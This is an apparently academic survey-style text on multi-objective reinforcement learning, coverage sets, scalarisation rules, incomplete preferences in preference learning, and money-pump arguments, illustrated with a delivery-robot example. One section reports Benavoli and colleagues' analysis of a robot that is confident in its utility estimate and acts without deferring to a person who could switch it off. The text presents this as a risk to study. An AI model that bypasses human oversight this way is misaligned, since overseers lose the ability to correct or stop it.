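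In *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, Abul Naga and Papi (2019) model how a decision maker might form a complete ranking by gradually learning to rank more pairs. Under their axioms, each new ranking preserves the previous one, and the preferences converge to one completion after finitely many steps.

A learner can safely discard dominated options only if later rankings preserve earlier ones. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic system whose designers treat pollution as one objective, then find that pollution is high around a school and make pollution near schools a separate objective. Similarly, if the robot's overseer later decides that quiet matters and Poor is the quietest delivery, Middling no longer dominates it. A learner that kept only the original front could not offer Poor.

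### When a smaller set is enough

The theorem allows every completion, but a designer can often rule some out. For example, if the objectives are quantities of goods sold on an open market, utility is typically a weighted sum with prices as the weights. Hayes and colleagues therefore advise designers to find out what they can about the user's utility and decide which kinds of policy are acceptable before choosing what to compute.

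For any class of utility functions, Roijers and colleagues define two sets:

- The undominated set contains every policy that is optimal for at least one utility in the class.
- A coverage set is a part of the undominated set that still contains an optimal policy for every utility in the class.

A coverage set can be smaller than the undominated set because it needs only one of the policies that tie for best. For weighted sums, the undominated set is called the convex hull, and a coverage set is called a convex coverage set. As we saw earlier, Middling is not best under any weights, so Fast and Careful form a convex coverage set. The coin flip between Fast and Careful is in the convex hull because it ties with them at equal weights, where all three score 5, but the coverage set can leave it out.

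If the designer knows only that more of each objective is never worse, the utility may be any increasing function of the scores. The learner then needs a Pareto coverage set, which contains at least one policy for each combination of expected scores on the Pareto front. Middling might now be best, for instance if utility is the lower of the two scores. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who wants to satisfy clients for two minerals. The owner may prefer a site with some of both, even if no weighted sum would select it.

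The set that the learner needs also depends on whether the agent may randomize:

| Utility of the expected scores | Deterministic policies only | Randomized policies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Convex coverage set: Fast, Careful | Convex coverage set: Fast, Careful |
| Any increasing function | Pareto coverage set: Fast, Careful, Middling | Convex coverage set, plus mixtures of its members |

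The bottom-right entry is surprising because the utility may not be a weighted sum. Suppose the robot follows Fast with probability p and Careful otherwise. Its expected scores are (10p, 10(1−p)), which lie on the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10). No policy can be above that line, since it would beat both Fast and Careful under equal weights. Any policy below the line is dominated by some mixture. For example, every mixture with p between 0.4 and 0.6 dominates Middling. The robot can therefore produce every policy the user could want by mixing Fast and Careful.

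Roijers and colleagues conclude that a Pareto coverage set, the field's usual target, is necessary in only one of these cases. That case matters because it excludes randomized policies, which people often have good reasons to reject. A patient might object to a doctor who picks a treatment by flipping a coin, and Hayes and colleagues warn against a policy that has any chance of releasing a reservoir's water onto a town.

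A deterministic policy can sometimes achieve a similar effect by alternating between actions. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from D. J. White, an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), always in the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the third option gives a discounted total of (10, 10). Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates it. To alternate, the agent has to remember which option it chose last, so in general a Pareto coverage set must include policies that depend on more than the current state.

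Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, note that some papers use the two kinds of coverage set interchangeably, although those papers' algorithms can find only a convex one. A user who receives such a "Pareto set" may never see a policy like Middling. If the designer knows nothing about the utility function, the utility-based approach doesn't narrow the set of candidates and, according to *MOMAland* (2024), falls back on the axiomatic approach.

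### Utility before or after averaging

The table applies the utility function to a policy's expected scores. The designer could instead apply it to each trajectory and then average the results. The order makes no difference for weighted sums, but it does for the lower of the two scores:

| Method | Middling | Coin flip between Fast and Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lower score of each trajectory, then average | 4 | 0 |
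| Average each score, then take the lower | 4 | 5 |

Researchers call the first method "expected scalarised returns" and the second "scalarised expected returns". *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends averaging first if the agent runs its policy many times and the user cares about the average result. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter, for whom the average matters if a flexible employer lets early arrivals make up for late ones, but who has to judge each journey separately if the employer fines every late arrival.

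Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a truck that supplies one of two clients, chosen at random, on each run. Both clients do equally well on average, but on every run one of them gets nothing and might cancel the contract.

If utility applies to each trajectory, the expected utility of a mixture is the average of its members' expected utilities, so randomizing can't do better than the best member. No mixture of Fast and Careful can then replace Middling. But a learner that compares expected scores would discard Middling, because a coin flip between Fast and Careful dominates it. The designer therefore has to decide whether utility applies to each trajectory or to the expected scores before the learner discards any policies.

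When Hayes and colleagues wrote their guide, nobody had defined a coverage set for utilities that apply to each trajectory. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) proposes a solution concept for this case. If the designer knows only that utility is increasing, they can safely compare policies using Massey's strong order, which ranks one policy above another only if it ranks higher under every increasing utility.

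Applying utility to each trajectory also makes planning harder. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that has already collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and can now add (4, 4) or (0, 5). If utility is the lower of the two totals, the results are:

| Collected so far | Utility after adding (4, 4) | Utility after adding (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| (3, 3) | 7 | 3 |

The best action depends on what the agent has collected, so ordinary dynamic programming on the current state fails.

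Averaging first has a different problem. Before the robot flips its coin, the flip is worth 5 and Middling is worth 4. But once the coin selects Fast, the expected scores are (10, 0), which are worth 0, so the robot would do better to switch to Middling. This violates the consistency condition that Colaço Carr and colleagues use to prove that an optimal policy remains optimal at every later point. The problem mostly disappears if the overseer judges a long series of deliveries by its average scores, because a Fast delivery today can make up for a Careful one yesterday.

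### Rules for picking one policy

Once the learner has a set of candidates, something has to select one of them. The choice can come from the overseer or from a rule:

| Rule | Choice without mixing | Choice with mixing, by expected scores | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the overseer | Fast, Careful or Middling | Any mixture of Fast and Careful | A new judgement |
| Weighted sum, with 0.6 on speed | Fast | Fast | An exchange rate |
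| Speed first, with care breaking ties | Fast | Fast | An absolute priority |
| Highest minimum score (maximin) | Middling | Coin flip | A common scale |
| Nash bargaining from (0, 0) | Middling | Coin flip | A fallback point |

Asking the overseer to pick a policy adds the least structure, since a single pick leaves the other policies unranked. If there are only a few policies, the designer can show the overseer the expected scores of each one. For larger sets, Hayes and colleagues describe a method that fits a statistical model of the overseer's utility to their answers about pairs of policies. This model again fills in comparisons that the overseer hasn't made.

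Fixed weights are simple, but their effects are hard to predict. Changing the weight on speed from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change the robot's choice, but changing it from 0.49 to 0.51 switches it from Careful to Fast. The weights also can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the scores, as the earlier example of doubling the care scores showed.

A lexicographic priority doesn't depend on units. But if speed comes first, the robot must accept any loss of care for the smallest gain in speed. Few overseers who hesitate between Fast and Careful would agree to that.

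Maximin requires a score of 4 for speed to be comparable to a score of 4 for care. Doubling the care scores changes the best mixture from Fast half the time to Fast two-thirds of the time. Raising only a policy's higher score doesn't change its maximin value, so a policy can tie with one that dominates it. The related Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) function is based on how far each score falls short of an ideal point. Roijers and colleagues use a version with weights and a small extra term that breaks such ties. They cite a proof that every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal under this function for some weights, so, unlike a weighted sum, it can select Middling.

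Bargaining solutions come from the theory of how people divide a gain. John Nash's solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over a fallback, which is what they would get if they failed to agree. If we treat speed and care as the parties and use (0, 0) as the fallback, Middling has a product of 16, the coin flip has 25, and Fast and Careful each have 0. Changing the units multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't affect the choice. The choice does depend on the fallback. If the fallback were to stay in the depot, with scores of (0, 8), the best mixture of Fast and Careful would use Fast only a tenth of the time.

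Hayes and colleagues write that "objectives are not agents," criticizing researchers who choose policies by letting objectives vote or by finding a Nash equilibrium between them. Neither method guarantees anything about the user's utility, and a Nash equilibrium may even be dominated. Nash's bargaining solution avoids domination, but the main criticism still applies because speed is not an agent owed a fair share of the robot's performance, and the overseer may care far more about one objective than the other.

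Other rules only narrow the front. Lorenz dominance assumes that a more equal division of the same total score is better. To apply it, we list a policy's lowest score, then the sum of its two lowest scores, and so on, and compare these lists by Pareto dominance. Fast and Careful both have the list (0, 10), Middling has (4, 8) and the coin flip has (5, 10). The coin flip therefore dominates the other three, but without it Middling and Fast remain incomparable. Like maximin, this rule needs a common scale, and it treats the objectives as interchangeable.

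### From ranked rewards to several objectives

In the robot example, the objectives conflict. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) shows that a multi-objective problem can also arise from a single reward function whose values are unknown. The paper assumes that each step earns one of a few possible rewards, and that the designer knows their order but not their sizes.

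Suppose a robot takes ten steps, and each one is bad, fair or good. Weng's method counts how many steps are at least fair and how many are good, then treats these two counts as objectives. Let a be the unknown difference in reward between fair and bad, and let b be the difference between good and fair. If a bad step earns 0, the three policies below have these values:

| Policy | Steps | At least fair | Good | Total reward |
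|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10 fair | 10 | 0 | 10a |
| Daring | 6 good, 4 bad | 6 | 6 | 6a + 6b |
| Mixed | 1 good, 7 fair, 2 bad | 8 | 1 | 8a + b |

Neither a nor b is negative, so a policy that dominates another on the two counts has at least as high a total reward. None of these three policies dominates another. Even is best if b is small compared with a, and Daring is best if b is large.

Weng describes the Pareto-optimal policies as those that are optimal for some admissible reward values. This is true if the robot may mix policies, but it can be false if the robot may not. For example, Mixed beats Even only if b is more than 2a, and beats Daring only if b is less than 0.4a, so Mixed is never optimal, even though it is on the front. The same is true of Middling under weighted sums. Total reward is a weighted sum of the counts, so the learner needs only a convex coverage set.

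Sometimes a designer can rank whole trajectories but not single steps. Weng shows that the method still works if there are as many ranked trajectories as possible rewards and their reward counts are linearly independent. Linear algebra then converts the unknown step rewards into unknown differences between neighbouring trajectories in the ranking. If one trajectory dominates another of equal length on the resulting objectives, its reward is again at least as high. The method needs a total order on the ranked trajectories, so it doesn't cover an overseer who finds some of them incomparable.

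Weng's translation also gives a reason to use the unweighted Chebyshev rule, which minimizes the largest shortfall from the best achievable score on each objective. He proves that this policy also minimizes the maximum regret, the most reward the agent could lose by not knowing the true values. In the example, the best counts are 10 and 6. The largest shortfall is 6 for Even, 4 for Daring and 5 for Mixed, so without mixing the rule selects Daring. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, Daring earns at most 4 less than the best policy. An overseer might accept this as a reason for caution when the rewards are unknown, but it isn't a reason to treat speed and care equally when the overseer knows both scores.

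### Securing one non-dominated policy

A designer may not need a list of candidates if any policy on the front would be acceptable. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid obstacles, and the run ends when it reaches the goal or hits an obstacle. One policy dominates another if, by every time step, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and is strictly better on at least one of these at some time step.

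Giving the goal the highest reward, obstacles the lowest, and all other "background" states something in between is not enough to rule out dominated policies. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 such reward functions at random for a small grid world containing lava, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies, though the percentage depends on the grid and on how they sampled. In one of their examples, the rewards are −1 for lava, −0.9 for each background step and 0 for the goal, so wandering quickly leads to a lower total reward than falling into the lava.

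Their solution is to require

r(obstacle) < r / (1 − γ) < r(goal)

where γ is the discount per step. The middle term is the total reward for wandering among background states forever. Zhou and colleagues prove that, whatever the environment, any policy that maximizes a reward of this kind is non-dominated.

The proof compares the totals for reaching each end point at different times. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the rewards are −2 for an obstacle, −0.1 for a background step and 1 for the goal. Wandering forever then gives a total of −1, so the condition holds. Reaching the goal gives 0.8 after one step and 0.62 after two, while hitting an obstacle gives −1.9 after one step and −1.81 after two. The total is always higher when the goal comes earlier or an obstacle comes later. A policy that dominated the optimal one would therefore earn a higher expected reward, which is impossible.

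Zhou and colleagues propose being indifferent between incomparable policies. Taken literally, this leads to the intransitivity described earlier, but their theorem doesn't depend on literal indifference. The designer only has to be willing to accept any policy on the front.

The reward values still determine which policy the agent follows. Zhou and colleagues ask whether a 5% higher chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle, and their partial order leaves this open. If both increases occur at the same step and come from runs that would otherwise wander forever, the discount scales the gain and the loss equally and can be ignored. With the rewards above, the goal is then worth 2 more than wandering and an obstacle is worth 1 less. The agent gains 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 and loses 0.08 × 1 = 0.08, so it accepts the risk. If the designer changes the obstacle reward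 from −2 to −3, the loss rises to 0.16 and the agent refuses. Both rewards satisfy the condition, so the theorem doesn't determine which one the designer should use.

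## Whether "incomparable" answers show conflict, ignorance or indifference

So far the delivery robot's partial order has come from its scores for speed and care, but in preference learning the agent has only the overseer's answers. An overseer who watches Fast and Careful and says "I can't compare these" may mean several things, and only some of them are reasons to compute a Pareto front.

### What the overseer might mean

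| Reason for the answer | What would change it | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and Careful are equally good | A small improvement to either | Record a tie and run either one |
| The difference is too small to notice | A larger difference or a closer look | Run either one, since a mistake costs little |
| The overseer wasn't paying attention | Asking again | Ask again |
| The overseer lacks a relevant fact | The fact | Supply it, and keep both until then |
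| Speed and care conflict, and the overseer has no rate of exchange | Perhaps nothing | Keep both on the front |

A missing fact justifies keeping a Pareto front only temporarily. Suppose the overseer can't rank the two deliveries without knowing whether the parcel contains glass or books. If the overseer will find out before the robot sets off, the robot should have both policies ready. If the overseer never finds out but can assign a probability to glass and a value to each outcome, they can rank the two policies by expected utility and no longer need the front.

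*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) discusses Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. Those who regard the Pareto front as the real target need the incompleteness to be assertive. Supporters of the utility-based view can accept either kind, because they expect the overseer to settle the comparison later.

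### How datasets lose the difference

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* let people say that one clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The algorithm stored "equally good" as a label that gave each clip half the weight, and excluded "can't compare" answers from the database. It also assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time. The method therefore accounted for ties and careless answers, but it learned nothing from a conflict between objectives. The clips lasted one or two seconds and people took three to five seconds on average to answer, so they had little time to work out whether a hard comparison was really impossible.

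Later researchers replaced the human with a simulated expert to test algorithms cheaply. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes one such benchmark that skips a pair as incomparable if the clips earn less than a threshold amount of reward, so "incomparable" there means roughly that neither clip shows anything worth judging. The simulated expert ranks behaviour by a single reward, so an algorithm can score well on the benchmark without encountering a conflict.

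Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) write in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that language model developers generally make annotators pick one of two answers and don't let them say the answers are incomparable. This is their description of common practice, not a survey of datasets.

### The Bradley-Terry contradiction

Forced choice and the half-and-half label can both lead the Bradley-Terry model to wrong predictions. Suppose overseers who must choose split evenly between Fast and Careful, and also between Careful and Fast+, a slightly faster version of Fast, but always choose Fast+ over Fast. In the model, an even split means equal utility, so u(Fast) = u(Careful) = u(Fast+). The model then predicts an even split between Fast+ and Fast, although everyone prefers Fast+.

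No set of utilities fits all three results, so training produces a compromise. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting utilities are about −0.76 for Fast, 0 for Careful and 0.76 for Fast+.

| Comparison | Overseers' choices | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast+ over Fast | 100% | 82% |
| Fast+ over Careful | 50% | 68% |
| Careful over Fast | 50% | 68% |

All three predictions are wrong, and more data in the same proportions would not improve them. The fitted utility ranks Fast+ clearly above Careful, so a robot that maximizes it will always choose Fast+, which the overseers' answers do not support. If the overseers press an "equal" button instead, the fit is the same, because the training loss treats a half-and-half label the same as an even split.

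Discarding the two pairs that involve Careful removes the contradiction but leaves no comparisons between Careful and any other trajectory. The network still assigns Careful a utility, which depends on how closely Careful resembles the trajectories that overseers ranked.

The contradiction refutes only the Bradley-Terry model, so the overseers may still have a total order. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person who has two utilities and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Let the weight on speed, w, average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Fast beats Careful when w is above 0.5, which is half the time. Fast+ beats Careful when 11w > 10(1−w), or when w is above about 0.476, which is about 59% of the time. But Fast+ beats Fast at any positive weight.

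On average, Fast and Careful are each worth 5 to this person, and Fast+ is worth 5.5. With the same half-point advantage over both, Fast+ is chosen over Careful 59% of the time and over Fast 100% of the time, because the choices are noisier when the objectives conflict. A model with one utility and a different amount of noise for each pair could fit these answers. Choice frequencies alone can't show whether the average weight is the person's real preference or just an average of the weights they waver between.

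Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) point out that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But someone who is indifferent between the options has no reason to choose the same one twice.

### Improving one option

A better test adds a third option, as the small-improvement argument does with Fast+. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok based a general test on this idea in 2006. If a person is indifferent between two options, the options are interchangeable, so someone who would accept either one but treats them differently when a third is available is indecisive rather than indifferent.

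*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment based on small improvements. Each participant chose a winning colour, red or black, and could win €15 by drawing a ball of that colour from one of two urns. One urn held 100 balls in an unknown mixture. The other held a known mixture, which changed by five balls from one question to the next over 21 questions. Participants could choose either urn or let a random device choose for them.

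Someone with a complete ranking should be indifferent at no more than one point, since five more winning balls would break the tie. Yet 48% of the 35 participants in the main analysis used the random device at least twice. Cettolin and Riedl had excluded 20 others for choices such as turning down a certain win. The button for the random device was labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", so people pressed it in cases that can't all have been ties. Annotators may well use an "equally good" button in the same way.

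In a second experiment, a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and 90% of the 40 participants analysed used the random device at most once. If participants in the first experiment had used it repeatedly because small differences were hard to notice, the same pattern should have appeared in the second. The two experiments suggest that participants used the device repeatedly because they didn't know the odds. Anyone allowed to count the balls in the unknown urn could have ranked every pair, so this is tentative incompleteness and gives no reason for a permanent front.

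A person with complete preferences might also value a coin flip for its own sake, for instance because it softens the effect of unknown odds. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, the published version by Cettolin and Riedl, therefore claims only that about half the participants violated the combination of complete preferences and certainty independence, the axiom that, roughly, mixing two options with the same sure outcome doesn't change their ranking. A follow-up experiment tested whether people would pay a little to randomize. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that about half of the repeated randomizers never paid, which fits indecision, and about a third always did, which fits a liking for randomization.

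### Paying to put off the choice

Letting people defer the choice is another way to tell indecision from indifference. Someone who is indifferent gains nothing by waiting, so even a small fee for deferring should make them choose now.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this idea with lotteries and sums of money. Participants could commit to the lottery, commit to the money, or wait a week to decide. Committing brought slightly higher prizes. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Cettolin and Riedl object that this assumes a link between incompleteness and the wish to stay flexible. A participant might have a complete ranking today and still accept a lower prize to wait, because they expect to know more or to feel differently in a week.

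Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran a similar test with real goods. They offered students menus of two to five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could select "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other if they later won a headset from that menu. The main results cover 282 people in the two experiments.

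About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once. They deferred at close to half of the menus, which averages to about one menu in six across everyone who had the option. People who deferred in the £1 experiment could try the headsets before making a final choice, while those who deferred in the 50p experiment learned nothing new, but the rates of deferral did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that people deferred mainly to get information, though the lower fee in the 50p experiment may have hidden an effect.

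Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested whether forced choice makes people inconsistent. Among those who could defer, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. The difference was statistically significant only when they pooled the two experiments. Part of it arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. After an adjustment for how often random choosers would pass the same test, the scores were 61% and 57%. In a third experiment, with money lotteries, the two groups showed no significant overall difference in consistency.

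The gap was much wider among people who scored high on an indecisiveness questionnaire. In the most indecisive third, 78% of those who could defer were fully consistent, compared with 47% of those who had to choose. In the least indecisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. If forced choice creates noise, it seems to do so mostly in people who would otherwise have declined to answer. We would expect this if they lacked a ranking, but the mechanical effect is probably also larger for people who defer more.

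However, a deferral doesn't always mean indecision. The £1 experiment included menus with only one headset, and 58 people deferred at one or more of these menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded those people from the main results because they had deferred when there was nothing to decide. Most annotation projects don't include a check like this.

### Asking people directly

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 online participants to compare pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's rankings and ties, but not their "don't know" answers, to predict which gamble that person would want in a question they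 had not seen, and based the payment on that prediction.

In one study, 39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, and they did so on an average of 3.3 questions out of 50. "Don't know" answers made up only 2–3% of comparisons, and ties made up 4.5%. The study included a replication, and the first group of 119 people and the second of 382 gave statistically indistinguishable results.

Several details help to show what these people meant:

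- When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said "don't know", so they understood the difference between the buttons.
- "Don't know" answers involved gambles that were further apart than those in ties. If people had said "don't know" because differences were too small to notice, the gambles should have been close together.
- "Don't know" answers took 10.5 seconds on average, against 8.8 seconds for a ranking. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, but there is no sign that people used the button to get through the questions faster.
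- In a version with known odds, 37% of participants said "don't know" at least once, almost the same as before. Uncertainty about the word of the day was therefore not the main cause.

The last result and Cettolin and Riedl's differ on how much indecision unknown odds add, but in both studies people rarely failed to compare simple gambles with known odds. Indecision nearly vanished in Cettolin and Riedl's study once the odds were known, and Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could rank or tie 97% of the pairs even with unknown odds. One possible reason for the difference is that Nielsen and Rigotti showed participants a list of recent words and their parts of speech, while participants in the other study had no clue about the unknown urn.

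Nielsen and Rigotti also argue that most people have gaps in their preferences that they don't report. Participants answered every question twice, once with the tie and "don't know" buttons and once without, in random order. When they ranked one gamble higher with the buttons available, they chose the other gamble without them 14% of the time. Some 95% of participants reversed at least one strict preference, but each person had stated about 45, and even an independent 7% chance of a slip on each would lead 96% of people to reverse at least one. Better evidence is that the questions with the most reversals were also the ones where other people most often said "don't know", though a question that is merely hard to work out could produce both.

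### The argument against forced choice

Benavoli and colleagues think forced choice has a worse effect than a poor fit. They consider a robot that has a plan and can act on it, do nothing, or defer to a person, who may let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from the person's choices. Deferring does no harm if the person always knows which option is better, but if the person makes mistakes and the robot is sure of its own estimate, deferring only adds a chance of error.

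The person with the varying weight shows how this could happen. The robot proposes to replace Careful with Fast+, and it estimates the person's average utility at 5 for Careful and 5.5 for Fast+. If it defers, it expects the person to approve 59% of the time, for an average of about 5.3, so it goes ahead without asking. The person found the choice hard and made no error, but forced choices make that difficulty look like unreliable judgement.

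Their remedy is to let the person answer "incomparable" and have the robot learn a vector utility. They prove that neither acting nor doing nothing then dominates deferring to a rational person. This doesn't guarantee that the robot will defer, because it may find the three options incomparable.

The argument holds only if the robot is certain of the person's utility. Benavoli and colleagues themselves show that a robot with one utility function may still defer if it tracks its uncertainty, so a designer could address the danger without giving up completeness.

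The reason the person can't choose also matters. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish conflicting utilities from what they call a limit of discernibility, where the person has one utility but can't perceive small differences in it. In that case, if the robot can perceive the difference and has no uncertainty, deferring is worse than another action even if the person is free to abstain. An "incomparable" button therefore protects the person's control only when the answers come from conflicting utilities, and the button alone can't show that they do.

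### Would more information or a finer scale be enough?

One argument for keeping the total order is that clearer questions would remove most "can't compare" answers. Its supporters can point to an experiment in which Nielsen and Rigotti hid payoffs from 200 new participants. When two gambles differed only in two unknown amounts, 36% said "don't know". About half did so when the payoffs appeared as complicated formulas. Only 3% did when the same unknown amount appeared in both gambles and so could not affect the ranking. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that, for simple gambles, forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well.

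But gambles for a few dollars are relatively easy to compare because every outcome is an amount of money. The headsets had several features with no common unit, and people who were allowed to defer their choice did so for about one menu in six. This rate isn't strictly comparable with the rate for gambles, because some menus held up to five headsets. Still, a robot's speed and care are more like the features of a headset than like two sums of money.

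A finer scale could also help. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a method that lets the expert record weak preferences by giving any value between 0 and 1. With only two buttons, an overseer who thinks Fast+ is very slightly better than Fast will choose it every time, just as if it were far better. On a scale, the overseer might give 0.52. Fast+ then scores only 0.08 above Fast in the Bradley-Terry model, and if the overseer rates both at 0.5 against Careful, the contradiction is too small to matter.

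The scale fails if the overseer still can't decide after a large improvement. Suppose a delivery that scores 15 for speed gets 0.8 against Fast but still gets 0.5 against Careful. To fit the 0.8, the model would have to place this delivery 1.4 above Fast, but to fit the other answers it would have to place the two level. A 0.5 is as ambiguous as an "equal" button, so finding out whether it means indifference requires testing how much one option can improve before the overseer's answer changes.

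An annotation project can use follow-up questions to distinguish conflict, ignorance and indifference. When an overseer answers "can't compare" for Fast and Careful, the designer can ask what information is missing and repeat the question once the overseer has it. If the answer stays the same, the designer can ask the overseer to compare an improved Fast (Fast+) with Careful, and Fast with an improved Careful (Careful+), increasing the improvements until the overseer chooses. If tiny improvements are enough in both comparisons, the designer can record a tie. If only large ones are enough, and the overseer gives the same answers when asked again, conflict is the most likely explanation. With 1,000 pairs and one in six unranked, asking three follow-up questions for each unranked pair would add about 500 questions.

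## Whether incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses

Suppose follow-up questions confirm that the overseer has no ranking between Fast and Careful, and the designer gives the robot preferences with the same gap. Critics who make the money-pump argument for completeness say the robot could then accept a series of trades that leaves it with a delivery it ranks below one it could have kept.

The robot starts with the delivery option Fast+, which scores 11 for speed and 0 for care. A dispatcher offers to swap Fast+ for Careful (0, 10). The robot ranks neither above the other, so it may accept. The dispatcher then offers to swap Careful for Fast (10, 0), and the robot may accept again because these two are also incomparable. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with Fast, although it could have kept Fast+, which is one point faster and just as careful. If it decides each swap by tossing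 a coin, this happens a quarter of the time.

A robot with a total order would never accept both swaps, because no complete ranking that puts Fast+ above Fast fits both choices. With incomplete preferences, each swap is an improvement at some exchange rate between speed and care, but no single rate supports both. The first is an improvement if a point of care is worth two points of speed, and the second if it is worth half a point of speed.

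### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doesn't rely on this version, because the robot is never required to swap. It might stop at Careful, and the dispatcher would gain nothing. A cautious robot would also refuse the first swap, which can't lead to anything better than Fast+ and may lead to something worse. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution, then uses that requirement to construct a series of offers that forces a loss.

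The robot again starts with Fast+. The dispatcher makes up to four offers, and the series ends as soon as the robot accepts one.

| Offer | The robot can switch to | What it may end up with if it declines | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast (10, 0) | (9, 0) or Careful | Switch |
| 2 | (9, 0) | Careful | Either |
| 3 | Careful (0, 10) | Fast+ or (0, 9) | Switch |
| 4 | (0, 9) | Fast+ | Either |

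The robot predicts its later choices before making earlier ones, so we read the table from the bottom. At the fourth offer, Fast+ and (0, 9) are incomparable, so it might choose either. If it declined the third offer, it could therefore end up with (0, 9), which is worse than Careful, and couldn't end up with anything better than Careful, so it would switch to Careful. The second offer would therefore be a choice between (9, 0) and Careful, which are incomparable. If it declined the first offer, it could end up with (9, 0), which is worse than Fast, and couldn't end up with anything better than Fast. The cautious robot therefore switches to Fast immediately, even though it could keep Fast+ by declining all four offers.

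Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument:

| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | If two options are incomparable, at least one of them can get slightly worse without the other becoming better than it |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If this is true of one of the two options, it is true of the other |
| Principle of Unexploitability | It is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free |
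| Irrationality of Single Sourings | It is irrational to pass up an option and then choose a slightly worse version of it |
| Principle of Rational Decomposition | If an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of the choices is irrational |
| Principle of Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later |
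| Decision-Tree Separability | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on options the agent can no longer reach |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally |
| Possibility | The series of offers could occur |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that would force an irrational choice in some possible situation are irrational in every situation |

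The first two hold automatically for the robot, because the gaps in its preferences come from Pareto dominance. The requirement of caution follows from four of the others. Swapping Fast+ for Careful and then Careful for Fast is irrational as a series, so one of the two swaps must be irrational. Fast+ is no longer available at the second swap, so by separability that swap isn't the irrational one. The first swap must therefore be irrational, whatever the robot does afterwards.

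*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasizes that the conclusion of a money-pump argument is not a theorem and that such arguments depend on substantive assumptions. It calls one assumption that is crucial to the case for completeness "likely false". It also distinguishes the philosophers' claim about rationality from the claim, common in AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. This difference matters for the last assumption in the table. Gustafsson holds that how often an agent meets such offers is irrelevant to whether its preferences are rational, but it is highly relevant to a designer, since a robot that never meets them loses nothing.

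### Refusing the swap

One reply is that an agent permitted to swap isn't required to. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, makes this precise by distinguishing two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to.

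Petersen proves that, without chance events, an agent that considers only the current offer can't be exploited if its preferences contain no cycle of "at least as good as" in which some step is a strict preference. Every transitive ranking meets this condition, which economists call Suzumura consistency. The result doesn't contradict Gustafsson's four offers, because the robot exploited there looks ahead. A robot that considered only the current offer would refuse Fast at once, since it already has Fast+.

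Being unexploitable is too weak a guarantee for most designers. In the original example, a robot that tosses a coin to decide on each swap is never forced to accept either one, but it still ends up with Fast a quarter of the time.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a stricter rule called inertia, under which an agent keeps what it has unless offered something better. An inert robot keeps Fast+ when offered Careful. Every swap it accepts is an improvement, so by transitivity it can't end up with anything worse than it started with. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain why people tend to stay with the status quo.

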